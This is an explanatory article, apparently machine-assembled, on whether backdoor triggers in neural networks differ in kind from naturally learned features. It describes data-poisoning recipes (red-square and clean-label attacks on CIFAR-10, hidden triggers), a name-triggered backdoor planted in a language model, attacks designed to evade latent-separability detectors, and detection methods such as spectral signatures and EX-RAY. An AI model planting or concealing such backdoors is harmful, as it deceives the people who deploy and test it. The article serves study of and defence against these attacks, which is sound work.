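# Whether backdoor triggers differ in kind from naturally learned features

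## What a backdoor trigger is and what "different in kind" could mean

A backdoor attack changes part of a machine-learning model's training data, or its weights, so that a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, makes the model give an output the attacker wants. The trigger may be a small patch or sticker in an image, a phrase in text, or a few lines of source code that never run. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so the attack is hard to notice when the owner tests the model on ordinary inputs before using it.

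Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave one of the first demonstrations of a backdoor in a modern neural network. They trained a detector for US traffic signs to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. The detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor, and it mislabelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

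Researchers largely agree on how backdoor attacks work, but they dispute what a trigger is. A classifier learns to associate whiskers with cats because its training images pair the two, and it learns to associate a yellow square with speed limits for the same reason. The only difference may be that someone put the square there on purpose. Or a planted pattern may differ in kind from a naturally learned one, in a way that careful enough inspection would reveal.

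### One attack from start to finish

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses it for one of the simplest backdoor attacks. The attacker picks 1% of the training images at random (500 out of 50,000), draws a small red square on each, and changes its label to "airplane" (class 0). About 50 of the 500 were already airplanes. The other roughly 450 are horses, frogs, trucks and other things now labelled "airplane".

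The victim trains a network on this set in the usual way, adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. On the 49,500 untouched images, the network can reduce the loss by using features such as wings, fur and wheels. Those features don't help it predict "airplane" for a picture of a frog. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such attacks, says mislabelling works because the image's content points to a class other than its label, so the trigger is the only thing that connects the image to the label, and the trigger is easy to learn. The network could also memorise the 450 mislabelled images one by one, but a single rule about red squares covers them all.

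After training, the network correctly classifies a new photograph of a horse. When the attacker draws the red square on the photograph, the network classifies it as an airplane. The same square works on photographs of trucks and on pictures made after the attack. A backdoor differs in this way from the better-known adversarial example, an input with a small alteration computed to fool a network nobody tampered with. Goldblum and colleagues write that adversarial alterations usually suit one input, and that the versions that carry over to many inputs and models are less effective. A backdoor trigger is meant to work on any input to any model trained on the poisoned data.

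The *trigger function* τ alters a training example, which is an image with its label. Here τ draws the square on the image and sets the label to "airplane". The *attack budget* α is the largest share of the training set that the attacker may alter, and the *poison fraction* is the share actually altered. The attacker splits the training set S into a part to poison, S_P, and a part to leave clean, S_C, where |S_P| ≤ α|S|. The victim then trains on S_C and τ(S_P).

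Two numbers measure the result of a backdoor attack. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. The attacker wants a high success rate and a clean accuracy close to what it would have been without the attack.

*Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports results for an attack that closely resembles the red-square attack, with a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the lower right corner of CIFAR-10 images. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, reports the score of the same network architecture trained without poisoned data.

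| Poison fraction | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 93.65% | n/a |
| 1% | 500 | 93.12% | 74.20% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.35% | 89.52% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.82% | 93.79% |

At 1% poison, the model loses about half a percentage point of accuracy, which would not worry an owner who has no untampered model to compare it with. The attack also fails on about a quarter of the triggered images at that level. Results depend heavily on the domain. For models that process source code, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for every attack configuration tested, even at 1% poison.

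The red-square attack is a *dirty-label* attack, in which poisoned examples get a wrong label. Anyone who looks at the frog can see the mistake. A *clean-label* attack leaves the labels correct. The attacker draws the square only on airplanes and hopes the network learns to associate it with them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this a realistic threat because outsiders often control the data but not the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a program file to a shared malware collection, but antivirus tools label it.

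Clean-label attacks are harder because an airplane with a red square still has wings, so the network can learn to classify it with little reliance on the square. Attackers can counter this by slightly distorting the airplanes first, which makes their ordinary content harder to learn from. Even with this distortion, when Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack succeeded 15.66% of the time, compared with 87.94% and 50.49% for two dirty-label triggers. Poisoning 5% raised the clean-label rate to 58.57%.

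*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) describes a variant in which the trigger is absent from the training images and first appears at test time. The attacker alters images of the target class very slightly, so that a network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of images that carry the trigger. Searching the training set for a repeated patch would therefore not reveal the trigger.

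### What people mean by "feature"

The claim that a trigger is "just a feature" has three meanings in the literature. Under one it is trivially true, under another it is true only of the poisoned data, and under the third it is an open question about a particular network.

In the broadest sense, a feature is any yes-or-no property of an input. Khaddaj and colleagues write it as a function φ that returns 1 if an image has the property and 0 if it doesn't. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains a small red square". The *support* of a feature is the set of training examples that have it, so the support of the red square is the 500 stamped images. Gu and colleagues had already described their trigger with a function of the same form. Under this definition, every trigger like the red square is a feature, but so are many properties no model would use, such as "the seventh pixel is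 slightly green". The useful questions about a feature are therefore how many examples support it and how strongly it affects the model's output.

A narrower meaning ties the feature to the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, take a feature to be a function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call f *ρ-useful* if

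E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. In words, the feature goes up and down with the label.

The red square is a useful feature of the poisoned training set. Let y be +1 for images labelled "airplane" and −1 for the rest. After the attack, about 10.9% of the training images carry the airplane label. The scaled feature f(x) is about 9.95 on the 1% of images with the square and about −0.10 on all others, so the average of y · f(x) is roughly 0.18. A perfect detector of the airplane label would score about 0.62. The square scores lower because it is rare, although every image that has it is labelled "airplane". In unstamped photographs, where red squares are unrelated to airplanes, its usefulness is zero.

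In this framework, standard training of a classifier distinguishes features only by their usefulness, because the loss has no term for where a correlation came from.

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, one list per layer, and each number is the activation of one neuron. In the third meaning, a feature is a direction in the space of these activations, that is, a combination of them that grows when a property is present. Gu and colleagues found an especially clear case in their traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active if and only if the trigger was in the image. This meaning overlaps with the previous one, because an activation is also a real-valued function of the input, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves treat the activations in a network's next-to-last layer as the features it uses.

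Recent work shows that a trigger in the input can correspond only loosely to a direction inside the network. *LLM Forensics* (2026) looks for triggers in a language model with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these directions detect the trigger well, but changing them gives no useful control over the behaviour. The directions that do give control are elsewhere in the model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of activation space that the network assigns to the attacker's label. The planted trigger moves inputs into that region, but other changes to the input can too. Containing a trigger such as a red square is therefore a different property from landing in that region, and a defense that removes one may leave the other in place.

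### Different in the data, in the model, or in origin

The question "Do triggers differ in kind from natural features?" combines three questions, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

The first question is whether a trigger can be distinguished from natural features in the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues say it can't, unless one makes assumptions about how natural images are distributed. Much practical defense work presupposes that it can. In discussing poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, NIST says that methods for cleaning training sets rely on the insight that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones.

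A trained model may reveal a backdoor attack even when the data look innocent. Tran, Li and Madry (2018) argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that it does, because poisoned examples leave a statistical trace in the representations a network learns. However, in most of the cases Saha and colleagues tried, the same method found none of their poisoned images.

The remaining difference is origin, which is a real difference because an attacker planted the trigger and nobody planted the whiskers. Gu and colleagues rely on it when they contrast adversarial examples, which they call bugs in non-malicious models, with backdoors that an attacker introduces. Whether it is a difference *in kind* is less obvious, because some patterns work like triggers in models whose training data nobody tampered with. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies these natural backdoors in models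 of source code, attributes the danger to a model's abnormal reliance on a feature, regardless of the cause. It concedes that the boundary between backdoors and legitimate features is not always clear.

Whether triggers differ in kind matters in practice because it affects whether a general detector can exist. Such a detector would distinguish planted patterns from natural ones in any dataset or model, with no prior assumption about the attack. Suppose 500 of the airplane photographs in a training set have a small red square in the corner. An attacker may have stamped them, or they may all come from one airport whose camera prints a red mark on every picture. The files can be identical in both cases, and training on them with the same settings and random numbers would then produce identical networks. A procedure that examines only the files or only the network must therefore return the same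 result in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. If origin is the only difference between planted and natural patterns, no inspection of data or models can be a general detector, and the defender needs either records of where the data came from or an assumption about what attackers do. If planted triggers always left a distinctive trace, the identical pair could not arise, and a general detector would at least be possible.

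A trigger can also be defined purely by what it does, regardless of its origin. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines it as a setting of a given patch of pixels that makes the network assign *every* input carrying it to class j. Whether such a setting exists has a definite answer for every network. For ReLU networks, a very common type, the paper proves that finding the answer is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and complexity theorists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. This result concerns the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier. Because the definition doesn't require an attacker, the airport's red mark would also count as a trigger if it were enough to make the network classify every image as an airplane.

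## The view that a trigger is one more feature of the data

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing in a training set separates a planted trigger from the features already there. They call the boundary between the two "largely artificial". Most defenders had treated poisoned examples as outliers, an approach borrowed from robust statistics, which studies how to learn from partly corrupted samples. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt that this approach suits images.

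### Why robust statistics carries over badly to images

In the standard problem, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from some distribution D, an adversary chooses the remaining ε, and the statistician wants to estimate a property of D, such as its mean. If D is a bell curve, one large enough value can move the average any distance but hardly moves the median. Statisticians can prove that the median's error is at most proportional to ε, though the proof relies on D being a bell curve.

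Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) show in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that some assumption of this type is unavoidable. In their example, a distribution has mean x, x comes up with probability ε, and no other value ever repeats. With clean data, the statistician can find the mean by waiting until a value comes up twice. An adversary who may replace a share ε of the sample can replace every copy of x, which leaves no information about the mean.

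Even a statistician who knows the exact shape of D faces some ambiguity. Let N(μ, 1) be a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1. If μ₁ and μ₂ are close enough, the adversary can choose junk distributions Q₁ and Q₂ so that

(1 − ε)·N(μ₁, 1) + ε·Q₁ = (1 − ε)·N(μ₂, 1) + ε·Q₂.

Both sides produce the same data, so no algorithm can tell which mean is the real one, even with unlimited samples. At ε = 1%, this ambiguity arises for means up to about 0.025 standard deviations apart, and it grows as the assumptions get weaker. Diakonikolas and Kane give an unavoidable error of order ε for bell curves, ε√log(1/ε) for distributions whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, and √ε for distributions known only to have bounded variance. Ignoring constants, these errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 at ε = 1%.

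For image datasets, researchers lack even the weakest of these descriptions. Khaddaj and colleagues note that there is almost no formal account of how such datasets are distributed. Whether a cat in a hat is an outlier depends on how often cats wear hats in the clean distribution, which nobody has specified. Outlier methods may still catch many real attacks, but without a description of the clean data they lose the guarantee that made robust statistics attractive.

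### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues support their view with three examples. In one, they attacked ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, by pasting computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and leaving the correct labels unchanged. When they later put hats on pictures from other classes, the trained model most often predicted "cat". The hat had become a trigger, but a detector that flagged the altered training images would be flagging correctly labeled pictures of cats in hats.

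The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, so a detector might have caught them by their lighting or edges. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that careful photo editing or an image generator could produce more realistic ones. The example still shows that a trigger can't always be identified by its content. A hat is also large enough to evade defenses that assume triggers are small.

In the second example, nobody touches the training data. Many pictures in ImageNet's "tennis ball" class contain a small yellow ball. Khaddaj and colleagues drew a small yellow circle on pictures from other classes, and the model reliably classified them as tennis balls. The example is slightly awkward because a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball does contain a tennis ball. A model that answers "tennis ball" is doing roughly what it was trained to do, whereas a model that classifies a stamped frog as an airplane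 is wrong. *Statistical Adversaries* (Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski, 2026) also reports signals in ImageNet that can act like triggers though nobody inserted them.

The third example, deer antlers on CIFAR-10, avoids this problem, since a truck with antlers is not a deer. It comes from *ABS* (Liu, Lee et al., 2019), which describes a scanner for backdoored networks. The scanner changes the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that push almost any image towards the same label. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, it constructs a pattern that activates the neuron and measures how many ordinary images the network gives that label when the pattern is applied.

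Liu and colleagues ran ABS on both backdoored and untampered networks. For some untampered CIFAR-10 networks, it produced an antler-like pattern that made them classify up to 80% of images as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, and the networks had learned this correlation. Liu and colleagues describe such features as "quite similar to trojan triggers", where "trojan" means backdoor.

In these experiments, however, a planted trigger was usually stronger than anything ABS found in an untampered network, which is a difference of degree. Of 20 untampered networks of one architecture, only two reached 80%, and most stayed below 65%. On backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the reconstructed triggers scored between 90% and 100%. These percentages are coarse because ABS had only one sample image per class. The gap was much wider for ImageNet, where the one untampered network scored 20% and the backdoored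 ones scored at least 90%.

Liu and colleagues also observed a planted and a natural pattern in the same network. They planted a yellow rectangle as a trigger for "airplane" and ran Neural Cleanse, an earlier scanner that searches for a small pattern that makes the network give every image a chosen label. Depending on its random starting point, the scanner had a 60% chance of returning something close to the yellow rectangle and a 40% chance of returning something that looked like a wing. Both patterns met the scanner's criterion, which did not favour the planted one.

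### Two histories, one dataset

The examples make the view plausible, but the logical support for it comes from an argument much like the one about the two bell curves. The airport camera in the previous section gave a simple version with fixed random numbers. Real training involves chance, and the argument still holds:

1. Take a dataset S and two histories that both end in S. In the innocent history, S came about through ordinary collection and labelling. In the malicious history, an attacker altered some of the examples.
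2. A training procedure receives S and some random numbers, which set the initial weights and the order of the images. The probability that it produces a given model depends only on S. Both histories therefore lead to the same distribution of models, and to the same distribution of anything one computes from those models.
3. A detector that works from S, or from models trained on S, therefore raises an alarm with the same probability q in both cases. In the innocent history, q is the probability of a false alarm. In the malicious history, 1 − q is the probability of missing the attack. The two error probabilities add up to 1.

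At least one of the error rates is therefore 50% or more, so the detector's worst case is no better than a coin toss. Training a thousand networks instead of one doesn't help, because it only gives a better estimate of a distribution that is the same either way.

The argument also covers training methods that try to resist attacks without reporting them. Suppose a test image shows a blurred animal in a hat. If cats really did wear hats more often than other animals, as in the innocent history, "cat" is a sensible guess. If an attacker added the hats, the model should ignore them, and "dog" may be a better guess. The model gives "cat" the same probability in both cases, so making it more accurate under one history makes it less accurate under the other.

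A feature that resembles a trigger can enter a dataset without anyone planting it. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "person", "car" and "horse". About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a small piece of text in a corner. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), the tag went unnoticed for almost a decade.

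Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a method that traces a prediction back to the pixels responsible for it. For certain horse pictures, a Fisher vector classifier (a type of image classifier common before deep networks) relied mostly on the corner with the tag. When they cut the tag out, the classifier's "horse" decision became much weaker. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse".

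Suppose the horse photographs had arrived without tags, and an attacker who wanted cars to be classified as horses had added the tags to exactly the pictures that have them now. This would be a clean-label attack, since every tagged picture shows a horse. The files would be identical to the real ones, so anyone who trained a Fisher vector classifier on them would get the same classifier, with the same mistake about the Ferrari. A detector that reported an attack on PASCAL VOC would be right only in the imagined case.

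Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained a deep network on these photographs, but cutting out the tag left its decision virtually unchanged. The argument still holds, because the deep network would also be the same under both histories. But the tag works as a trigger only for some training procedures, so the files alone are not enough to tell whether a pattern is a trigger. The deep network did recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding that preprocessing had added at the image borders, and changing the padding strongly affected its output.

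### How far the argument reaches

Under this argument, it may still be possible to find a pattern even though the data can't show who put it there. Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically sorted the classifier's explanations for horse pictures into four groups. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the tag, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. Someone looking at these groups can see that a tag has nothing to do with being a horse, and would want to remove its influence whether or not an attacker was involved.

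For many purposes, then, a defender doesn't need to know where a feature came from, only whether it is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label without being part of what makes the label correct. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves compare detecting a trigger to detecting hats, backgrounds or any other spurious feature. But neither a feature's origin nor its spuriousness can be determined from the dataset alone. To judge that a source tag is spurious and a mane is not, someone has to know what a horse is, and that knowledge comes from outside the 9,963 files.

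The argument covers only procedures that have nothing but the dataset to work with, so the most direct way around it is to use outside information. A defender who still has the original photographs can compare them with the training files and see whether someone added the tags. A second collection of horse pictures from other sources would show that the tag doesn't generally accompany horses. The deep network in Lapuschkin and colleagues' experiment had been trained on other images before PASCAL VOC, so it also had some outside information. The two classifiers differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show whether this is why the network didn't rely on the tag.

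The argument also requires that the same data could have arisen innocently, which is far-fetched for most published attacks. If careless labellers mistakenly called an image an airplane once in a thousand times, independently each time, the chance that they would mislabel all of the roughly 450 images in the red-square attack this way would be 10⁻¹³⁵⁰. A faulty import script that stamps images and resets their labels could produce the same files innocently, but a defender would want to remove those images as well.

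One can state the limit precisely. How strongly a dataset S points to an attack depends on the ratio

P(S | attack) / P(S | no attack).

The ratio is very large for the red square under almost any reasonable assumption about labelling errors, but it could be close to 1 for the horse tags. S alone doesn't determine either probability, so someone has to supply both, and the detector's accuracy depends on how good those estimates are. Attackers can reduce the ratio by keeping the labels correct, though this usually lowers the attack's success rate.

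Khaddaj and colleagues therefore establish less than their summary claims, which is that triggers are indistinguishable from natural features without knowledge of the data's structure. The hats, the tennis ball and the antlers are examples, not a theorem, and formal impossibility results come from other work. The examples show that *some* triggers look like natural features, or are natural features. This refutes any claim to detect every possible attack, but it leaves open how well a detector can do against the attacks people actually mount.

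In line with this narrower reading, Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defense must make assumptions, so they examine which ones existing defenses make and how each can fail. Some defenses assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can design poison that doesn't. Others assume that training on poisoned examples doesn't help the model on clean ones, but well-made clean-label poison can. Still others assume that a model can reach good accuracy using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can alter, but many useful features are rare. Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, because if it isn't, some other feature would work better as a trigger.

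### How clean data can create a trigger

If a trigger is a feature like any other, its effect should depend on the rest of the training set, as a natural feature's does. Whiskers help a classifier recognise cats only because the training set also contains animals without whiskers. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case, in which poisoned examples do almost nothing until someone adds clean data.

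In one of their experiments, they continued training a small network that already classified handwritten digits. The new training set contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the wrong label "7", together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. Every 0 to 4 in the training set has both the patch and the label "7", so the network can fit the data by relabelling those digits without relying much on the patch.

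Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the trigger patch. The 500 poisoned images stayed the same, but the network now classified 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, compared with at most 0.3% without the patch. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the jump depended on the clean images showing the same digits as the poisoned ones, not just on the amount of clean data.

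The effect is even larger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for the other prompts they tested. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect. Removing the names from all examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings they tried.

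They explain this with a small regression model. Each poisoned example contains both a task, continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, the name. Poisoned data alone cannot show which of the two goes with German. Training also has a penalty that keeps the new model close to the original. This penalty acts like additional examples without the German trait, of which *a* contain only the task and *c* contain only the trigger. The task is a much larger part of the input than one name, so *a* is much smaller than *c*, and the model attributes German to the task. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the German never appears. The share of the trait that shows up when an ordinary question contains the trigger is

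L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000, L is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness to 72% is not evidence for the model. What the formula does explain is why unrelated clean data (q = 0) doesn't help, and in the experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions did bring the German answers back to zero.

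The trigger's support, as the previous section uses the term, stays at 5,000 examples while its effect on the model goes from nothing to a working backdoor. Whether "Michael" is a trigger therefore depends on the whole training set, and no one could tell by inspecting the 5,000 lists alone. This fits the view of Khaddaj and colleagues well. A detector with access to all 105,000 lists could still, in principle, use the same contrast the model learned from, so the combined dataset doesn't necessarily look innocent.

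Not every backdoor needs this help. Gemma-3-4b-it, another small language model, learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data. The optimizer matters too. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma with plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, it never answered Michael in German. But where the effect occurs, someone who tests a batch of outside data for safety by training a model on that batch alone may find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by merging the batch with clean data of the same type.

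## The view that planted triggers leave recognisable traces

People who build detectors mostly accept that a network learns a trigger the way it learns anything else, but they claim that a trigger is an odd thing to learn. For example, a red square has to make the network classify frogs, trucks and horses as airplanes despite everything else in the picture, and a network that does this should differ measurably from one that doesn't. Since 2018 they have found such differences in thousands of backdoored networks. Khaddaj and colleagues' point that every defense rests on an assumption applies to these detectors too.

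### Spectral signatures

The red-square attack leaves about 5,450 training images labelled "airplane", and about 450 of them show something else. The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* looks for those 450 as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole set, poison included.
2. Take all images with one label and record each one's activations in a late layer as a vector R(x).
3. Subtract the average vector R̄ from each, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
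4. Find the direction v in which the cloud is most spread out. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of centred activations.
5. Score each image by its squared projection, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², and remove the highest scores. A defender who expects at most k poisoned images per class removes 1.5k.
6. Repeat for every label and train a new network on what is left.

The direction v should point at the poison for the following reason. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations of the poisoned and the clean images in the class, and let ε be the poisoned share. The covariance matrix of the whole class, which describes its spread in every direction, is

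Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is extra spread along Δ. If it is large enough, v lies close to Δ and the poisoned images get the high scores. Tran, Li and Madry prove that a good cut-off exists whenever ‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For the red square, ε is about 0.083, so the two averages must be about 8.5σ apart. With 50 mislabelled images instead of 450, they would have to be about 25σ apart.

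A network might separate the groups this far because the trigger alone determines the label, so training amplifies the trigger's signal. Tran, Li and Madry's experiments support this explanation, since the signal was too weak to find when they ran the method on raw pixels. The trace is therefore in the network's learned representation of the data, and someone who looks only at the images may miss it.

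They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers shaped like a pixel, an X or an L. With 500 poisoned images, it left at most seven of them in any run on their main architecture. In one typical run, attack success fell from 89.8% to 1.5% after retraining, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poisoned images. With 250 poisoned images, the method left at most one when the attack had succeeded at least 95% of the time, but between 1 and 57 when it had succeeded less than 90% of the time. This fits the explanation, since a weakly learned trigger is amplified less.

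The method evidently works in some cases where its proven guarantee doesn't apply. The averages and singular values reported for two of the attacks imply that the groups were only about 4σ and 6σ apart, assuming 500 poisoned images. The proof requires a separation of about 8σ at that level of poisoning.

The paper's reviewers at NeurIPS 2018, where it was published, worried that the method might mistake a natural subgroup for poison, such as the bears, dogs or cats in a class called "mammals". The published version tests this by combining cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and the method still removed every poisoned car labelled "pet" in all eight runs. But cats and dogs each make up half of that class, so neither looks like a small contamination. One reviewer also wanted a test with harmless outliers, which is closer to the real difficulty. The horse photographs with source tags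 from the previous section are a legitimate minority with a strong feature in common, and none of the six steps would distinguish them from poison.

The method also removes images whether or not there was an attack. A defender who sets k to 500 discards 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean.

### Activation clustering and its second test

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, use the same separation in a different way. They start from the idea that poisoned and clean examples get the same label for different reasons. For example, a network labels a real speed-limit sign by its usual features, but gives a poisoned stop sign the same label because of its stop-sign features plus a sticker. They take the last hidden layer's activations for one label, compress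 them to a few dimensions and split them into two clusters. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, more than 99% of the poisoned examples landed in a different cluster from the legitimate ones.

The splitting algorithm always returns two clusters, even for clean data, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes, so Chen and colleagues offer three further tests for whether either cluster is poison. One flags a cluster that is much smaller than the other, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half. Another measures how well the two clusters separate, using a cut-off ideally based on trusted clean data. The most informative test trains a new network without the suspect cluster and then classifies the removed images. The new network classifies stop signs with stickers as stop signs, which shows that their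 training labels were false.

That last test works only if the poisoned examples have false labels. In a clean-label attack, the removed airplanes would be classified as airplanes, and the cluster would pass as legitimate.

Developers still build on both methods. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines them in a tool for scanning medical image classifiers.

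### When the two groups don't separate

Both methods assume what Khaddaj and colleagues call *latent separability*, that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) confirms that this holds for a diverse set of published attacks, but also presents the exceptions mentioned in the previous section, which were designed to avoid separation. Separation is therefore a common by-product of backdoor attacks, but an attack can succeed without it.

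It can also fail when nobody is trying to avoid detection. In an example from the 2021 overview, which used a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the activations of poisoned and clean images did not separate well. Tran, Li and Madry had also used single-pixel triggers, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the attack and the network.

One negative result supports the view that planted triggers leave recognisable traces. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images containing natural-backdoor samples from clean sets. If planted triggers usually form a separate cluster and natural ones usually don't, the two differ measurably, at least on average. *EX-RAY* is an attempt to use a difference of this type as a test.

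### Comparing a trigger with the difference between two classes

The motivation for *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) came from TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Teams received hundreds of trained models and had to identify those with backdoors. Scanners such as ABS, which reconstruct a possible trigger from the network, kept raising false alarms. *EX-RAY* reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in round 2 had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one of these models, two classes of synthetic traffic sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small central symbol. ABS reconstructed a "trigger" that looked like the target class's symbol.

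Liu and colleagues reasoned that a natural trigger should consist of the features that already distinguish the two classes, as this symbol does. A planted trigger should consist of something else. Their procedure takes a trigger that a scanner has found, a victim class V that it changes, and the class T that it produces:

1. Choose a late layer and find the smallest set of feature maps (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern) such that swapping their values between images of V and T also swaps the predicted labels. Record the set as a mask M₁ with a number from 0 to 1 for each map.
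2. Do the same for images of V with and without the trigger. This gives a mask M₂.
3. Call the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough, that is, if Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂) for a chosen threshold β.

Suppose a layer has five feature maps, and swapping the third and fifth is enough to exchange the two octagons. The trigger counts as natural if it also works through the third and fifth, since the overlap is complete, and as planted if it works through the first and fourth, since there is no overlap. When the masks disagree, a further check tests whether each mask works in place of the other.

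The swap has to work in both directions, because an image of V can turn into T by gaining features of T or by losing features of V, and a one-way test misses one of these. In one clean model, the one-way masks shared a single entry, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily.

The table compares ABS alone with ABS using EX-RAY as a filter, on the TrojAI training sets. "Polygon" triggers are coloured shapes stamped on the image, and "filter" triggers are Instagram-style colour filters. Liu and colleagues let ABS search for large triggers so that it would raise many false alarms.

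| TrojAI models | Backdoored / clean | ABS alone: found / false alarms | ABS with EX-RAY: found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygon | 276 / 552 | 254 / 218 | 198 / 19 |
| Round 2, filter | 276 / 552 | 260 / 293 | 204 / 32 |
| Round 3, polygon | 252 / 504 | 235 / 208 | 200 / 46 |
| Round 3, filter | 252 / 504 | 213 / 334 | 149 / 39 |
| Round 4, polygon | 143 / 504 | 137 / 355 | 105 / 53 |
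| Round 4, filter | 361 / 504 | 331 / 376 | 242 / 46 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms, but it also discarded 15% to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had found. On the competition's hidden test sets, a tuned version came first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3. Its area under the ROC curve was about 0.90 each time, which means that, given one backdoored and one clean model, it would rate the backdoored one as more suspicious about nine times in ten.

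This is good evidence that planted triggers in TrojAI tended to differ from natural ones. EX-RAY's errors show that it measures whether a trigger is relevant to the difference between two classes. In one backdoored model, the trigger was a red polygon, and one of the victim and target signs happened to have a red border while the other had a white one. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural because redness already separated the classes. In a clean model with two nearly identical signs, almost any small disturbance changed the label, including patterns that looked like neither sign, and EX-RAY classified one of those patterns as planted. Planted triggers are usually irrelevant to the difference between the classes, but an attacker can choose a relevant one, and clean networks can be sensitive to irrelevant ones.

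EX-RAY determines what is relevant to each class from a few clean images of that class, which the defender has to supply. Because these images are outside information, the argument about two histories in the previous section does not apply to it. However, the result can depend on which images the defender has. A source tag could enter the mask for "horse" and count as natural if some of the clean horse pictures carried it, but could count as planted if none did.

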